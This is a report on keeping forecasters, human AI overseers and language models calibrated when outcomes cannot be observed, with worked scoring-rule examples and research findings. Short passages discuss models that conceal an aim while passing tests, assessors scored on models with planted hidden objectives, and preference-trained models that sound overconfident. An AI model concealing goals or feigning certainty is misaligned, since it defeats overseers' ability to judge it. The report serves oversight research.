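# Keeping AI systems and human overseers calibrated when outcomes are never observed

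## What calibration means when no outcome arrives

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a person or machine assigns to claims and how often those claims turn out to be true. Of the claims that a calibrated forecaster puts at 80%, about 80% are true. Weather forecasters have checked their calibration this way for about a century. The check is easy because forecasters soon see whether it rained, and after enough days anyone can compare the forecasts with the weather.

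Many judgments about AI are never checked against an outcome. A researcher puts the probability of an AI catastrophe before 2100 at 10%. An official is 90% sure that a safety rule which parliament voted down would have prevented at least 400 deaths. An assessor who has watched a new model pass its tests is 95% confident that it is safe to deploy. Any of these people may be far too sure, or not sure enough, but we can't check, because 2100 is decades away, the rejected rule has no effects to count, and the model's safety depends partly on how it would act in situations it has not yet been in. An overseer, meaning a person or AI system that judges the work, advice or trustworthiness of an AI system, routinely makes such judgments.

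In this report, "ground truth" means the actual answer or outcome against which someone could score a judgment. A question "resolves" when its outcome becomes known.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose three forecasters each judge the same twenty claims, of which ten are true.

| Forecaster | Stated probability | Claims | True claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 10 | 8 | 80% |
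| Anna | 20% | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Ben | 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Carla | 95% | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Carla | 5% | 10 | 2 | 20% |

Anna and Ben are both calibrated. Ben only looked up the base rate (half of such claims are true) and gave it as his answer all twenty times. That doesn't help anyone decide which claims to believe. Unlike Ben, Anna also shows discrimination, meaning that she gives higher probabilities to claims that turn out true than to those that turn out false. Carla discriminates exactly as well as Anna but is overconfident.

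Ben's trick works anywhere. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy points out that anyone can look impressively calibrated by forecasting fair coin flips at 50%. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) cite a mathematical result from 1998 showing that a forecaster can guarantee good calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does, by following a partly random procedure that uses no meteorology. They conclude that calibration alone is the wrong test of expertise. The procedure still needs outcomes, though, because it keeps adjusting to the record of past days.

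Calibration is still worth having because it lets people plan. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, treats planning as the whole purpose of probabilities. If a set of forecasts is calibrated, their sum is the number of events that will occur. A regulator who approves a hundred models rated "95% safe" should therefore prepare for about five failures. If only 80% of models with that rating are safe, about twenty will fail, and the regulator could not have learned this from how well the assessor ranks the models.

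Checking calibration also takes many outcomes. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of methods, reproduces a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten bands. The band from 40 to 49% holds fifteen forecasts, and rain followed eight of them, or 53%. This is only weak evidence that the forecasts were too low, because if the chance of rain had been 45% every time, eight or more of the fifteen days would still be wet about one time in three.

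### Two scores, and the term that needs the outcome

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the same forecast scores 0.22 if the claim is true and 1.61 if it is false.

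The Brier and logarithmic scores diverge when an assessor is extremely confident and wrong. Suppose one assessor says with 99% confidence that a model is safe, another says so with 99.9% confidence, and the model turns out to be dangerous. Their Brier scores are nearly the same (0.980 and 0.998), since the Brier score can never exceed 1. Their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 6.9, and this penalty grows without limit as confidence in the wrong answer approaches certainty.

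Averaged over the twenty claims, Anna's Brier score is 0.16, Carla's is 0.1825 and Ben's is 0.25. Foster and Hart split the score into two parts. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the frequency of true claims at that probability. The other part measures how mixed the outcomes remain among claims given the same probability. Carla's score is Anna's 0.16 plus 0.0225 for miscalibration. Ben's 0.25 comes entirely from the second part, because he gives every claim the same probability. Carla therefore scores better than Ben, even though she is overconfident and he is perfectly calibrated. The logarithmic score ranks the three in the same order (0.50, 0.64, 0.69).

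Both scores are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. To prove this for the Brier score, let $p$ be the probability the forecaster believes, $q$ the probability they report, and $y$ the outcome.

$$\text{(1)}\quad \text{score} = (q-y)^2$$

$$\text{(2)}\quad \text{expected score} = p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

$$\text{(3)}\quad \phantom{\text{expected score}} = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

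Only the first term of line 3 depends on the reported probability $q$. It is zero when $q = p$ and positive everywhere else, which completes the proof. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 from saying 70% and 0.25 from saying 90%. A plausible-looking alternative, the plain distance between $q$ and $y$, lacks this property. The same person would then expect 0.42 from saying 70% and 0.30 from saying 100%, so exaggerating would improve their expected score.

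Line 1 requires the outcome, $y$. Lines 2 and 3 concern only beliefs, but they describe what the forecaster expects from a calculation that somebody will actually carry out, and nobody can do so without $y$. If the organisers replace $y$ with another quantity $z$ that they can observe, such as a panel's verdict or an early indicator, the same algebra shows that the best report is the forecaster's expectation of $z$. A forecaster scored against a panel will therefore honestly predict the panel's verdict, and how much that prediction reveals about $y$ depends entirely on how the panel's verdicts relate to the truth.

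A less obvious failure occurs when $y$ is available in some states of the world and missing in others. If a catastrophe would leave nobody to compute scores, the forecaster is penalized only when it doesn't happen. The expected score is then $(1-p)q^2$, so the best report is zero regardless of what the forecaster believes. Random checks avoid this problem if the probability of a check depends on neither the report nor the outcome, because they only multiply line 3 by a constant.

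### Five ways for an outcome to be missing

| Why the outcome is missing | Example | Check that remains |
|---|---|---|
| It is too distant | An AI catastrophe by 2100 | A full check, too late for the decisions at stake |
| It is counterfactual | Deaths that a rejected policy would have prevented | None on the single case; experiments can estimate averages over groups |
| It is visible only for some cases | Whether a prisoner turns violent if released | A full check on the prisoners who go free, none on the others |
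| It is hidden inside a system | Whether a model that passed its tests conceals an aim | A partial check, through later conduct or through test systems whose secrets the experimenters know |
| There is no agreed fact | Whether a policy's benefits justify the harm it does to a few | None; judges can only compare their verdicts |

Some long-range forecasts can't be scored even after their dates have passed. Open Philanthropy looked for old ones to score and found many of them unusable. One from 1964 predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 but didn't define the word. Another, from 1967, predicted that the American population aged 14 and over would be about 232 million in 2000, but the two available sources disagreed substantially, and one of them counted people from 15. Small differences in wording also matter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*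 (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. A forecaster who didn't specify which of the two they meant could spend about seventy years either claiming success or saying the outcome was still to come.

Watching places that adopted a policy can give a misleading answer about what would have happened if others had adopted it, as Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) show in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. For example, one market might forecast mortality if a government adopts a health measure, and another might forecast mortality if it does not. Traders may correctly predict higher mortality with the measure even though it saves lives, because governments find the political will to adopt it only when many people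 are already dying. Both forecasts can be calibrated while the difference between them has the wrong sign as an estimate of the measure's effect. Choosing at random who gets the policy removes this distortion, but it reveals only the average effect, not what would have happened to a particular person or country under the other choice.

When outcomes are visible only for some cases, the judgment itself may decide whether a check takes place. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, considers the probability that Cain, a prisoner up for parole, will commit a violent act within two years of release. If the board finds the risk too high, Cain stays in prison and nobody learns whether the board was right. The same happens when a developer shelves a model on an assessor's advice. The assessor's record will then cover only approved models, and an assessor who is penalized for every visible mistake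 can avoid all penalties by approving nothing. Outcomes can also stay hidden because checking them takes too much work. Srinivasan and colleagues mention social media platforms, which have difficulty establishing that a post is misinformation. A platform could thoroughly investigate any single post but not all of them, though it can choose which ones to investigate, and can do so at random.

Whether a model conceals an aim is a fact about the present, so settling it does not strictly require waiting for later events or knowing what would have happened in other circumstances. It is still hard to settle, because good behaviour in tests is equally consistent with an honest model and a deceptive one. Deployment settles the question only if the model does deliberate harm, since even a year of good conduct leaves it open. Experimenters can also build models with a known ground truth, for example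 by training in a hidden objective, and score assessors exactly on those models. They then have to argue that planted objectives resemble the ones that might arise unplanned.

Moral judgments, and the moral part of policy judgments, are harder to check than any of these. Some philosophers hold that moral questions have true answers, but no amount of waiting, experiment or measurement will produce an answer that the disputants would accept. A forecast of what a citizens' jury will decide is easy to score; in the terms of the proof, the jury's decision is a $z$. Much of what people call policy judgment is factual, however ("this rule will delay releases by three months"), and that part can be separated out and scored on its own.

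The assessor from the opening has two of these problems. The model's disposition is hidden, and the assessor can see how the model behaves in the world only if they approve it.

### Whether an unresolved forecast can be calibrated

Höltgen defines a finite set of forecasts as calibrated when the probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. A single forecast with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 can't meet this definition, because the number of events that occur is either 0 or 1. So "a calibrated 10% for catastrophe by 2100" has no meaning by itself, even once the outcome is known. It has meaning only if the forecast is treated as part of a set or if calibration is replaced with another requirement.

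On the frequency reading, the researcher's 10% is calibrated if it belongs to a class of 10% forecasts of which about one in ten come true. The forecasts in the class that resolve provide evidence about those that do not. Höltgen gives a bound on how far such evidence can mislead. If a large pool of forecasts runs 20 percentage points too high on average, at most about a tenth of all possible samples of 200 forecasts would show an average error below five points, and at most 0.4% of samples of 500 would. A good record on a large sample is therefore strong evidence about the whole pool if the sample resembles a random draw. The forecasts that resolve do not resemble one, because they tend to concern nearer, more precise and more measurable things than the forecasts that never will.

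Someone then has to choose the class of cases over which to measure calibration. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assessor has called 200 models "95% safe" and 190 of them proved safe. Twenty of the 200 were the most capable models of their day, and only 14 of those (70%) proved safe, compared with 176 of the other 180 (98%). Now the assessor says "95% safe" about a new model that is the most capable yet. The assessor is perfectly calibrated over the full record but badly overconfident about the most capable models, so the decision about the new model may depend on which class is used.

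Every case belongs to many groups, and calibration within one of them does not determine the right probability for the case. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that the statistics cannot solve it. Hu writes about the fairness of risk scores for people, but the point also applies here. Requiring calibration in every group does not solve the problem either, because a critic of any imperfect forecaster can group together exactly the cases the forecaster got wrong, and calibration will fail within that group.

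Dawid blocks this last move by admitting only groups that someone could pick out in advance from the information the forecaster had, such as all Tuesdays that follow two rainy days. If two forecasters work from the same information and both stay calibrated on every such group, their forecasts must agree, but only in the limit of an endless sequence. Changing the forecasts for any finite number of cases would not change the result of any test, so the tests still don't determine the probability of any single case. A forecaster with more information will also arrive at different probabilities, which can be equally valid.

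Höltgen denies that there is a problem here. In Höltgen's view, probabilities are outputs of methods, and people should pick a method they can expect to be calibrated on the sets they care about. That is good advice for an insurer, or for someone who decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. Höltgen concedes that it works much less well for a handful of grave decisions, because calibration on so small a set is too much to hope for. Approving the most capable model yet built is such a decision. Hu's point still holds in these cases. Somebody must defend the choice of class using knowledge of AI systems, because the scores cannot justify it.

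The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective school of probability, defined probability without a reference class. Costa's *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST"* interprets his remark as meaning only that probability is not an objective property of the world. On de Finetti's view, a probability is a person's degree of expectation, shown by the odds at which that person would bet. The researcher's 10% then describes the researcher's own expectation, and there is no true probability to compare it with. Others can still require a person's probabilities to be coherent, which means that a single probability distribution could produce all of them. Someone who gives a 12% probability to a catastrophe by 2060 and 10% to a catastrophe by 2100 is incoherent, since the second period includes the first. A bookmaker could buy and sell bets at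 those prices so that this person lost money whatever happened.

Coherence is a weak requirement. One researcher can give a claim a probability of 1% and another 90%, and both can be coherent. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, shows that de Finetti also expected probabilities to come from rigorous reasoning on all the available evidence, and that the common view that he allowed any coherent opinion is a caricature. This second requirement concerns the quality of the reasoning, but it provides no way to score it.

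Berkovitz also points out that de Finetti assigned probabilities only to events that someone could verify, a restriction most accounts of him leave out. The reason is that a bet on an unverifiable event is never settled, so an incoherent bettor loses nothing. De Finetti came to prefer a Brier penalty, because a bookmaker gives people a motive to disguise their real odds, but that penalty can't be calculated without $y$ either. Taken strictly, then, the subjective reading does not require even coherence of a judgment that nothing could ever settle. De Finetti kept the idea of verification loose and allowed highly idealised kinds, so the catastrophe by 2100 certainly qualifies, and a model's concealed aim may. If an uncheckable claim has checkable consequences, coherence still partly constrains the claim's probability, because it has to be consistent with the probabilities of those consequences.

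Both readings can be applied to an event that happened once. Three days after announcing that American troops had killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan, President Obama told an interviewer that beforehand it had been "a 55/45 situation" whether bin Laden was there at all. Dawid, who uses the example, asks whether the outcome justified the figure in any sense. Because bin Laden was there, a 55% forecast earns a Brier score of 0.20 and a 90% forecast would have earned 0.01 (lower is better), but one result cannot show that 90% was the better judgment. On the frequency reading, the figure has to be judged against a class of cases, such as Obama's other judgments at 55% or houses that analysts had picked out on circumstantial evidence, and different classes may give different answers. On the subjective reading, the figure only has to state Obama's own odds and fit with 45% for the alternative, so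 an adviser who sincerely said 95%, with 5% for the alternative, would also have passed.

The forecast of a catastrophe by 2100 is harder to assess because there are no earlier AI catastrophes to form a class of events. The researcher's other 10% forecasts could form a class of judgments, and some of those will have resolved. But Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters may be well calibrated on short-term, well-specified questions and still be poorly calibrated on long-term, fuzzy ones. Evidence could support or weaken this claim. The subjective reading doesn't rule out either the 1% or the 90% forecast.

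Dawid combines the two. Asked about Cain, he would consider everything he knew and state the odds at which he would bet. He would expect others to trust those odds only as far as his forecasts in other cases had held up against the outcomes. In this sense, calibration is a property of the judge or the method, not of the unresolved forecast. Extending it to a question without an outcome requires a reason to believe that the judge performs on that question as they did on questions whose outcomes were observed.

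## What happens to human confidence without feedback

People often confuse the claim that judges without feedback stay overconfident with the claim that they grow more overconfident over time. Suppose an assessor of AI models is 90% confident on average and right 75% of the time. If both figures are the same ten years later, the assessor has a stable gap of 15 points. If confidence has risen to 97% while accuracy is still 75%, the gap has grown to 22 points. This change in the gap between confidence and accuracy over time is called calibration drift. A single test can reveal a gap, but to detect drift, researchers have to test the same people repeatedly and measure both confidence and accuracy each time, which they do much less often.

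### Weather forecasters and physicians

The best-known evidence compares weather forecasters with physicians. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, examined many thousands of rain forecasts made in Chicago over four years. The forecasts were close to perfectly calibrated. When forecasters said 30%, it rained about 30% of the time, and the match was similar at other probabilities. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981), in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, had physicians estimate the probability of pneumonia in 1,531 patients who came to a clinic with a cough, and used chest X-rays to determine which patients had it. When the physicians put the probability near 90%, only about one patient in five had pneumonia.

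An obvious explanation is that weather forecasters get feedback that physicians may not. A forecaster knows by the next day whether it rained. A patient wrongly diagnosed with pneumonia may take antibiotics, recover from what was really a cold, and never come back, so the physician counts the case as a success.

But forecasters and physicians weren't randomly assigned to good or bad feedback, and their jobs differ in other ways. Forecasters routinely state numerical probabilities and answer the same question hundreds of times a year. If a physician misses a pneumonia, the patient may die, which is a reason to overestimate the probability. Pneumonia is also uncommon among people who cough, so anyone who neglects the base rate will overestimate it. The comparison shows that experts can be badly overconfident after years of practice, but not whether the physicians were any better calibrated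 when they started.

### More material, more confidence

In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments*, Oskamp (1965) gave 32 judges, eight of them clinical psychologists, the life story of a young man in four instalments. After each instalment, the judges answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him and stated their confidence, but were not told which answers were right. Each question had five options, so random guessing would get about 20% right.

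| Material read so far | Average confidence | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First instalment | 33% | 26% |
| Two instalments | 39% | 23% |
| Three instalments | 46% | 28% |
| All four | 53% | 28% |

In Oskamp's study, the gap between the judges' confidence and their accuracy grew from 7 points to 25. The missing feedback may not have caused this calibration drift, because the judges also received new material at every stage and there was no comparison group that learned the answers along the way. The safest reading is that people treat the amount they have read as evidence of how much they know. An overseer who reads another thousand pages of a model's transcripts could become more confident in the same way, even if none of those pages helps show whether the model is hiding an aim.

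### Seeing only the accepted cases

Many judges get feedback only on the cases they accept. *Confidence in Judgment* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1978) uses this to explain why people keep believing in judgments that have little or no validity. Imagine an employer who hires 100 of 1,000 applicants, and 90 of the 100 do well. The employer concludes that the interviews work. But if 90% of all the applicants would have done well, choosing at random would have worked about as well. To find out whether the interviews add anything, the employer needs to know how the rejected applicants would have done. Being hired can also help people succeed, for example through training and support, and the employer may credit the interviews for that too.

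*Constructivist Coding* (Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, 2007) proposes that when people don't see an outcome, they remember the one they expected, rather than leaving the case out of memory. Suppose a recruiter forms an expectation about an applicant and then decides whether to hire them. If the recruiter hires the applicant, they see the outcome and remember it. If they reject the applicant, they see no outcome and remember their expectation ("unsuitable") as though they had observed it. Their next judgment then draws on both kinds of memory.

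The two accounts predict opposite errors. People who remember only the accepted cases will overestimate how common good cases are, because they accepted the promising ones. If people instead fill in the outcomes they never saw with their own expectations, they will underestimate how common good cases are and select too few.

*Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) describes an experiment by Elwin and colleagues. Sixty-four people used four cues, such as the number of staff, to predict whether companies would make a profit. Half the companies were profitable. One group of 32 saw the result for every company over 120 training trials. The other group had 240 trials but saw results only for the companies they selected. Both groups then judged 60 more companies without feedback. The group trained on every outcome selected 52% of them, and the group with selective feedback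 selected 33%. A model that stored expectations as if they were outcomes predicted 48% and 34%.

Surprisingly, selective feedback did not impair performance. This may be partly because the selective group had twice as many training trials. Another reason may be that hiring too strictly only slightly reduces accuracy. Ghaffarzadegan models a recruiter's impressions as noisy scores, with an average of 0 for unsuitable applicants and 1 for suitable ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. If half of the applicants are suitable, the best policy is to hire everyone who scores above 0.5, which gives the right decision 69% of the time. A recruiter who hires only those above 1 takes about a third of the applicants, like the people trained on selective feedback, and is still right 67% of the time. The table shows what this stricter recruiter would remember about 1,000 applicants after storing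 every rejection as correct.

| Group | Actual number | Number in the recruiter's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Hired and suitable | 250 | 250 |
| Hired and unsuitable | 79 | 79 |
| Rejected but suitable | 250 | 0 |
| Rejected and unsuitable | 421 | 671 |

The recruiter counts 921 of the 1,000 decisions as right, but the correct number is 671. So a judge can lose almost no accuracy and still believe they are right 92% of the time. They will also believe that a quarter of applicants are suitable when half are. An assessor who shelves AI models on suspicion is in the same position.

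Ghaffarzadegan's simulation also shows how the hiring standard rises. With full feedback, a recruiter raises the threshold after each bad hire and lowers it after each good applicant turned away, so it settles near the best level. With selective feedback, a recruiter who assumes that every rejection was right only raises it. The simulation reproduces the 33% figure under many combinations of skill, learning speed and trust in one's own rejections, so the experiment doesn't prove that people count every rejection as correct. But in every combination that fits, the simulated recruiters underestimate how many good applicants they turned down.

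Henriksson, Elwin and Juslin (2010), in *What Is Coded Into Memory in the Absence of Outcome Feedback?*, found further support for constructivist coding in three experiments. Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012), in *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, found only partial support. They gave people 300 learning trials, with feedback either on every trial or only after positive decisions, and varied the share of positive cases (20%, 50% or 80%). Full feedback produced the best performance, but the difference was small by the end. People who got feedback only after positive decisions made fewer of them when the base rate was 50% or 80%, but not when it was 20%. A plausible reason is that when few cases are positive, assuming a rejected case was negative is usually right. From their simulations, the researchers identified overconfidence on the trials without feedback as a possible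 cause.

Trust between people shows the same pattern. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, showed participants short videos of strangers and asked whether they would trust each one in a game played for money. Participants greatly underestimated how many strangers were trustworthy, and paying them for accurate estimates did not remove the error. Feedback on every stranger reduced it. Participants who got no feedback, or got it only after trusting someone, remained more cynical than those who got feedback on every stranger.

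The judge's goal also affects whether wrong beliefs get corrected. In the recruitment experiments in Elwin's *Living and Learning* (2012), participants who aimed for high performance hired few applicants and kept their wrong beliefs about who was suitable. When the task was to learn, participants hired more people, saw a more representative sample, and revised those beliefs. Organisations can get a similar benefit by checking a random sample of rejected cases or by correcting statistically for the missing outcomes.

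### Confidence as a substitute for reward

Everything so far can explain how overconfidence lasts, but some evidence suggests that confidence also rises by itself when feedback stops. In *The value of confidence*, Ptasczynski, Steinecker and colleagues (2022) had 64 people learn how much money various items were worth. On each trial, a participant chose between two items, rated their confidence from 0 to 10, and saw a scratch card with the reward. Partway through most blocks, the experimenters left the card covered for 5 to 15 trials. Participants knew they would still receive the money at the end, so only the information was missing.

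During the trials without feedback, accuracy did not change (p = 0.726), but confidence rose (p = 0.002). Participants also tended to repeat their earlier choices more consistently, though this trend was not quite significant (p = 0.064). Some of the extra confidence seemed to last after feedback returned. Confidence then averaged 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 in blocks where feedback had never stopped. This difference is significant only on a one-sided test.

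Ptasczynski and colleagues suggest that the brain uses confidence as a stand-in for reward. In their two-step model, $c$ is a person's confidence in the current choice, $\bar{c}$ is the confidence the person has come to expect, and $v$ is the value the person gives to the chosen item.

$$\text{(1)}\quad \bar{c} \leftarrow \bar{c} + \alpha\,(c-\bar{c})$$

$$\text{(2)}\quad v \leftarrow v + \gamma\,(c-\bar{c})$$

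The difference $c-\bar{c}$ in both lines is the confidence prediction error, computed before either update. It is positive when someone feels surer than usual. The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set how fast expected confidence and value change. For illustration, suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, $\gamma$ is 8, expected confidence is 0.6 and current confidence is 0.8. Expected confidence rises only to 0.62, while the item's value rises by 1.6. The item looks better next time, so the person picks it with even more confidence, which again exceeds expectation. An initial preference can strengthen this way without any new information about the item. Language models trained on their own answers can enter a similar loop.

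This model fitted people's choices better than models in which values stayed fixed or faded. People who adjusted most to real rewards also tended to adjust most to their own confidence (a correlation of 0.52), so quick learners are not protected from this effect. The researchers are cautious about the mechanism, however. The theory predicts that participants' own ratings of the items should spread apart over the trials without feedback, but they did not do so significantly. A simpler model, in which choosing an item raises its value regardless of confidence, makes many of the same predictions. The researchers also suggest that exaggerating one's preferences may help preserve them as memory fades.

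Another reason to be cautious about treating this as evidence of overconfidence is that a confidence rating of 6 out of 10 is not a 60% probability. In the experiment, confidence rose while accuracy stayed flat, but someone who began underconfident could have become better calibrated as their confidence rose.

A person's own confidence can also be a useful signal. *Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback* (2018) starts with the example of a radiologist who can confirm a suspected tumour only through surgery. It reports that people who were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones learned more without feedback. If people are much more confident when they are right, rewarding themselves for being confident mostly means rewarding correct answers.

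### When practice without feedback helps and when it hurts

Whether self-reinforcement improves a person's judgment seems to depend on how good the judgment was when feedback stopped. *When unsupervised training benefits category learning* (Bröker, Love and Dayan, 2022) illustrates this with sheep and goats. Most people tell them apart by wool, which works for typical animals but fails for woolly goats. The tail is a better guide, because goats hold theirs up and sheep's hang down. Someone who relies on wool can practise for a lifetime, get most animals right, and grow more attached to the wrong rule.

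Bröker and colleagues built an artificial version of the task. An obvious feature gave the right answer for most items and the wrong answer for a few, while subtler features gave the right answer for all of them. The researchers withdrew feedback from everyone after the same number of trials. By then the fast learners had found the subtle features, and they kept improving without feedback. The slow learners still relied on the obvious feature, and they got worse at the items where it gave the wrong answer. Averaging the two groups could make it look as if practice without feedback has no effect.

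The experiment measured only accuracy, but it matters for calibration because falling accuracy can widen the gap between confidence and accuracy, just as rising confidence can. If confidence also rises in both groups, as Ptasczynski's results suggest it might, the people with the wrong rule become more confident while becoming less accurate. The people with the right rule also become more confident, and their confidence may be justified, but an observer who saw only confidence could not tell the two groups apart.

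*Demystifying unsupervised learning* (Bröker, Holt and colleagues, 2024) argues that people reinforce their own predictions when nobody corrects them, and that this explains the conflicting results in the literature on unsupervised learning. A Bernstein Network summary of that work, *The Power and Pitfalls of Learning Without Feedback* (2024), applies the idea to radiologists, who get structured feedback early in their careers and gradually lose it. The evidence suggests that practice alone does not steadily improve their performance.

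Persistent overconfidence therefore has much stronger support than drift. Experiments that varied the feedback people received show that selective feedback preserves mistaken beliefs, and the pneumonia estimates show how large the errors of experienced professionals can be. The evidence for drift comes from four instalments of a case history and from runs of at most fifteen trials. None of these experiments followed anyone for months or years, the period that matters for a standing panel of AI assessors. Anyone setting up such a panel should expect any initial overconfidence among its members to persist, but there is much less evidence about whether it would grow, or how fast.

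### What feedback can and cannot repair

With prompt and accurate feedback, people get better at knowing when they are right. Frömer and colleagues (2021), in *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning*, asked 40 people to press a button after a certain interval, without telling them how long it was. After each press, participants predicted how far off they had been, rated their confidence in that prediction, and then saw their actual error. Over about 250 trials each, their predictions improved, and so did the link between confidence and the precision of those predictions. People with a stronger link also learned the interval faster.

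The researchers warn that some of the improvement may be an artefact, because participants tended to place their predictions near the middle of the scale early on, when they knew little about the interval. What they call calibration is also closer to discrimination, since it measures whether people are more confident when their predictions are more precise. Better-calibrated participants learned faster, but this is a correlation, and general skill at the task could explain both.

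The sheep-and-goats results suggest that the timing of feedback also matters. The Bernstein Network reports a similar pattern for motor skills, where removing feedback early can make performance decline, while removing it later preserves or even improves it. An organisation that can check only a limited number of cases might do well to do much of the checking at the start, and to continue until each assessor performs well on the unusual cases, because a good average score could hide reliance on a cue, like wool, that fails on them.

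Even with plentiful feedback, people are slow to correct a wrong idea of how a problem is structured. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2020) studied base-rate neglect, the habit of ignoring how common something is when interpreting new evidence about it. Most participants in their main condition started with this error. The researchers compared them with people given a version of the problem that offered similar chances to learn but left no room for the error. In the main condition, learning was slow and still only partial after 200 rounds of feedback, and few overseers will ever see that many resolved cases of the kind that matters most to them.

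Feedback can also mislead. *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback-truth gap* (2026) measures how much more closely learners follow feedback than the truth. The gap appeared in artificial neural networks, in people tracking which of several options was rewarded as the odds reversed, and in people learning from rewards and punishments. It changed over time differently in each group, but all three overcommitted to feedback at some point. The networks memorised wrong labels and became worse at handling new data. An assessor trained on a panel's verdicts could similarly learn the panel's mistakes.

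## What happens to model confidence when training has no ground truth

Researchers can train the same language model twice, once with feedback and once without, and compare the results. They can't do this with a radiologist, so the effect of missing outcomes is easier to isolate in models than in people.

### Two ways to read a model's confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, first assigning a probability to every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability it assigns to "B" measures its confidence in answer B. For longer answers, researchers can ask the same question many times and count how often each answer comes up. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. That number can differ from the other measures. For example, a model might answer B in 60% of samples but state that it is 95% sure.

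Pretraining, the long first stage of training, tends to calibrate a model's probabilities. The model predicts each next token in a huge body of text and is penalized by the logarithmic score. The actual next token is always available because somebody has already written the text. The score is strictly proper, so if "B" follows a certain kind of question 70% of the time, the model gets the lowest expected penalty by assigning "B" a probability of 70%. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that further training on example answers with this kind of penalty gave a small Qwen model well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and training on preferences made calibration worse.

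The ground truth in pretraining is what people wrote, which is not always true. Where most texts repeat a mistake, the best-scoring model repeats it confidently. Pretraining also never compares a model's stated confidence with whether its answer was right.

### Training on human preferences

After pretraining, developers train a model to follow instructions and give answers that people like. In a common method, people pick the better answer from each pair, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. People's choices take the place of the truth, like the quantity $z$ in the earlier proof, so the model learns to sound sure if people prefer answers that do.

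OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and several other early studies found that calibration got worse at this stage. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the change in six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, using a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Their main measure was expected calibration error. To calculate it, they sorted answers into bands by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving fuller bands more weight. These are the averages over the six models:

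| Version of the model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 68.1% | 6.2 points | 0.153 |
| Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | 71.8% | 19.3 points | 0.217 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat format | 72.9% | 22.0 points | 0.232 |

Calibration worsened much more in some models than in others. Calibration error rose from 5.7 to 10.9 points in the larger Llama model and from 6.2 to 42.1 in the smaller Gemma model. The models' stated confidence was even less accurate. When asked for a percentage for each of the four options in turn, the pretrained models had an average error of 39 points, and the tuned models in chat format had an average error of 61. A model that stated 86% for every option would also have an error of about 61 points, since only one option in four is right.

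Instruction tuning usually combines example answers with preference training, so these figures do not isolate the effect of preferences. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to doing so. It reports the results of training two instruction-tuned models further against a reward model built from human preferences. Calibration error rose in all four comparisons, for example from 42.9 to 51.2 points for a Qwen model on school arithmetic problems. Accuracy also fell in all four, by 6.9 points in that case, so worse answers rather than greater confidence may account for much of the increase in calibration error.

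Missing ground truth isn't the only cause of overconfidence, because rewarding correct answers can produce it too. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that this follows from the structure of the reward. Take a group of questions that the model cannot tell apart, each with two possible answers. Let $p$ be the chance that the model's favourite answer is right, and $q$ the share of samples in which it gives that answer. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is

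$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

Whenever $p$ is above one half, this keeps rising until $q$ reaches 1. Scoring forecasts by their absolute distance from the outcome has the same flaw. Developers can add a reward for calibrated stated confidence, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) do in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, but developers need the right answers to calculate it.

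### Confidence in a model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether models are more confident in answers that appear to be their own. They showed each model a question with one of its four answer options filled in, either in the model's own turn or in the user's, and asked how likely that answer was to be right. They tested every option in both positions.

Models were more confident when the answer was in their own turn. The average difference was 16 points when the researchers read the probability of the word "true", 18 points when they asked for a percentage, and 27 points when they asked for a phrase such as "somewhat high". In OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points. The pattern also appeared on arithmetic problems and questions without listed options.

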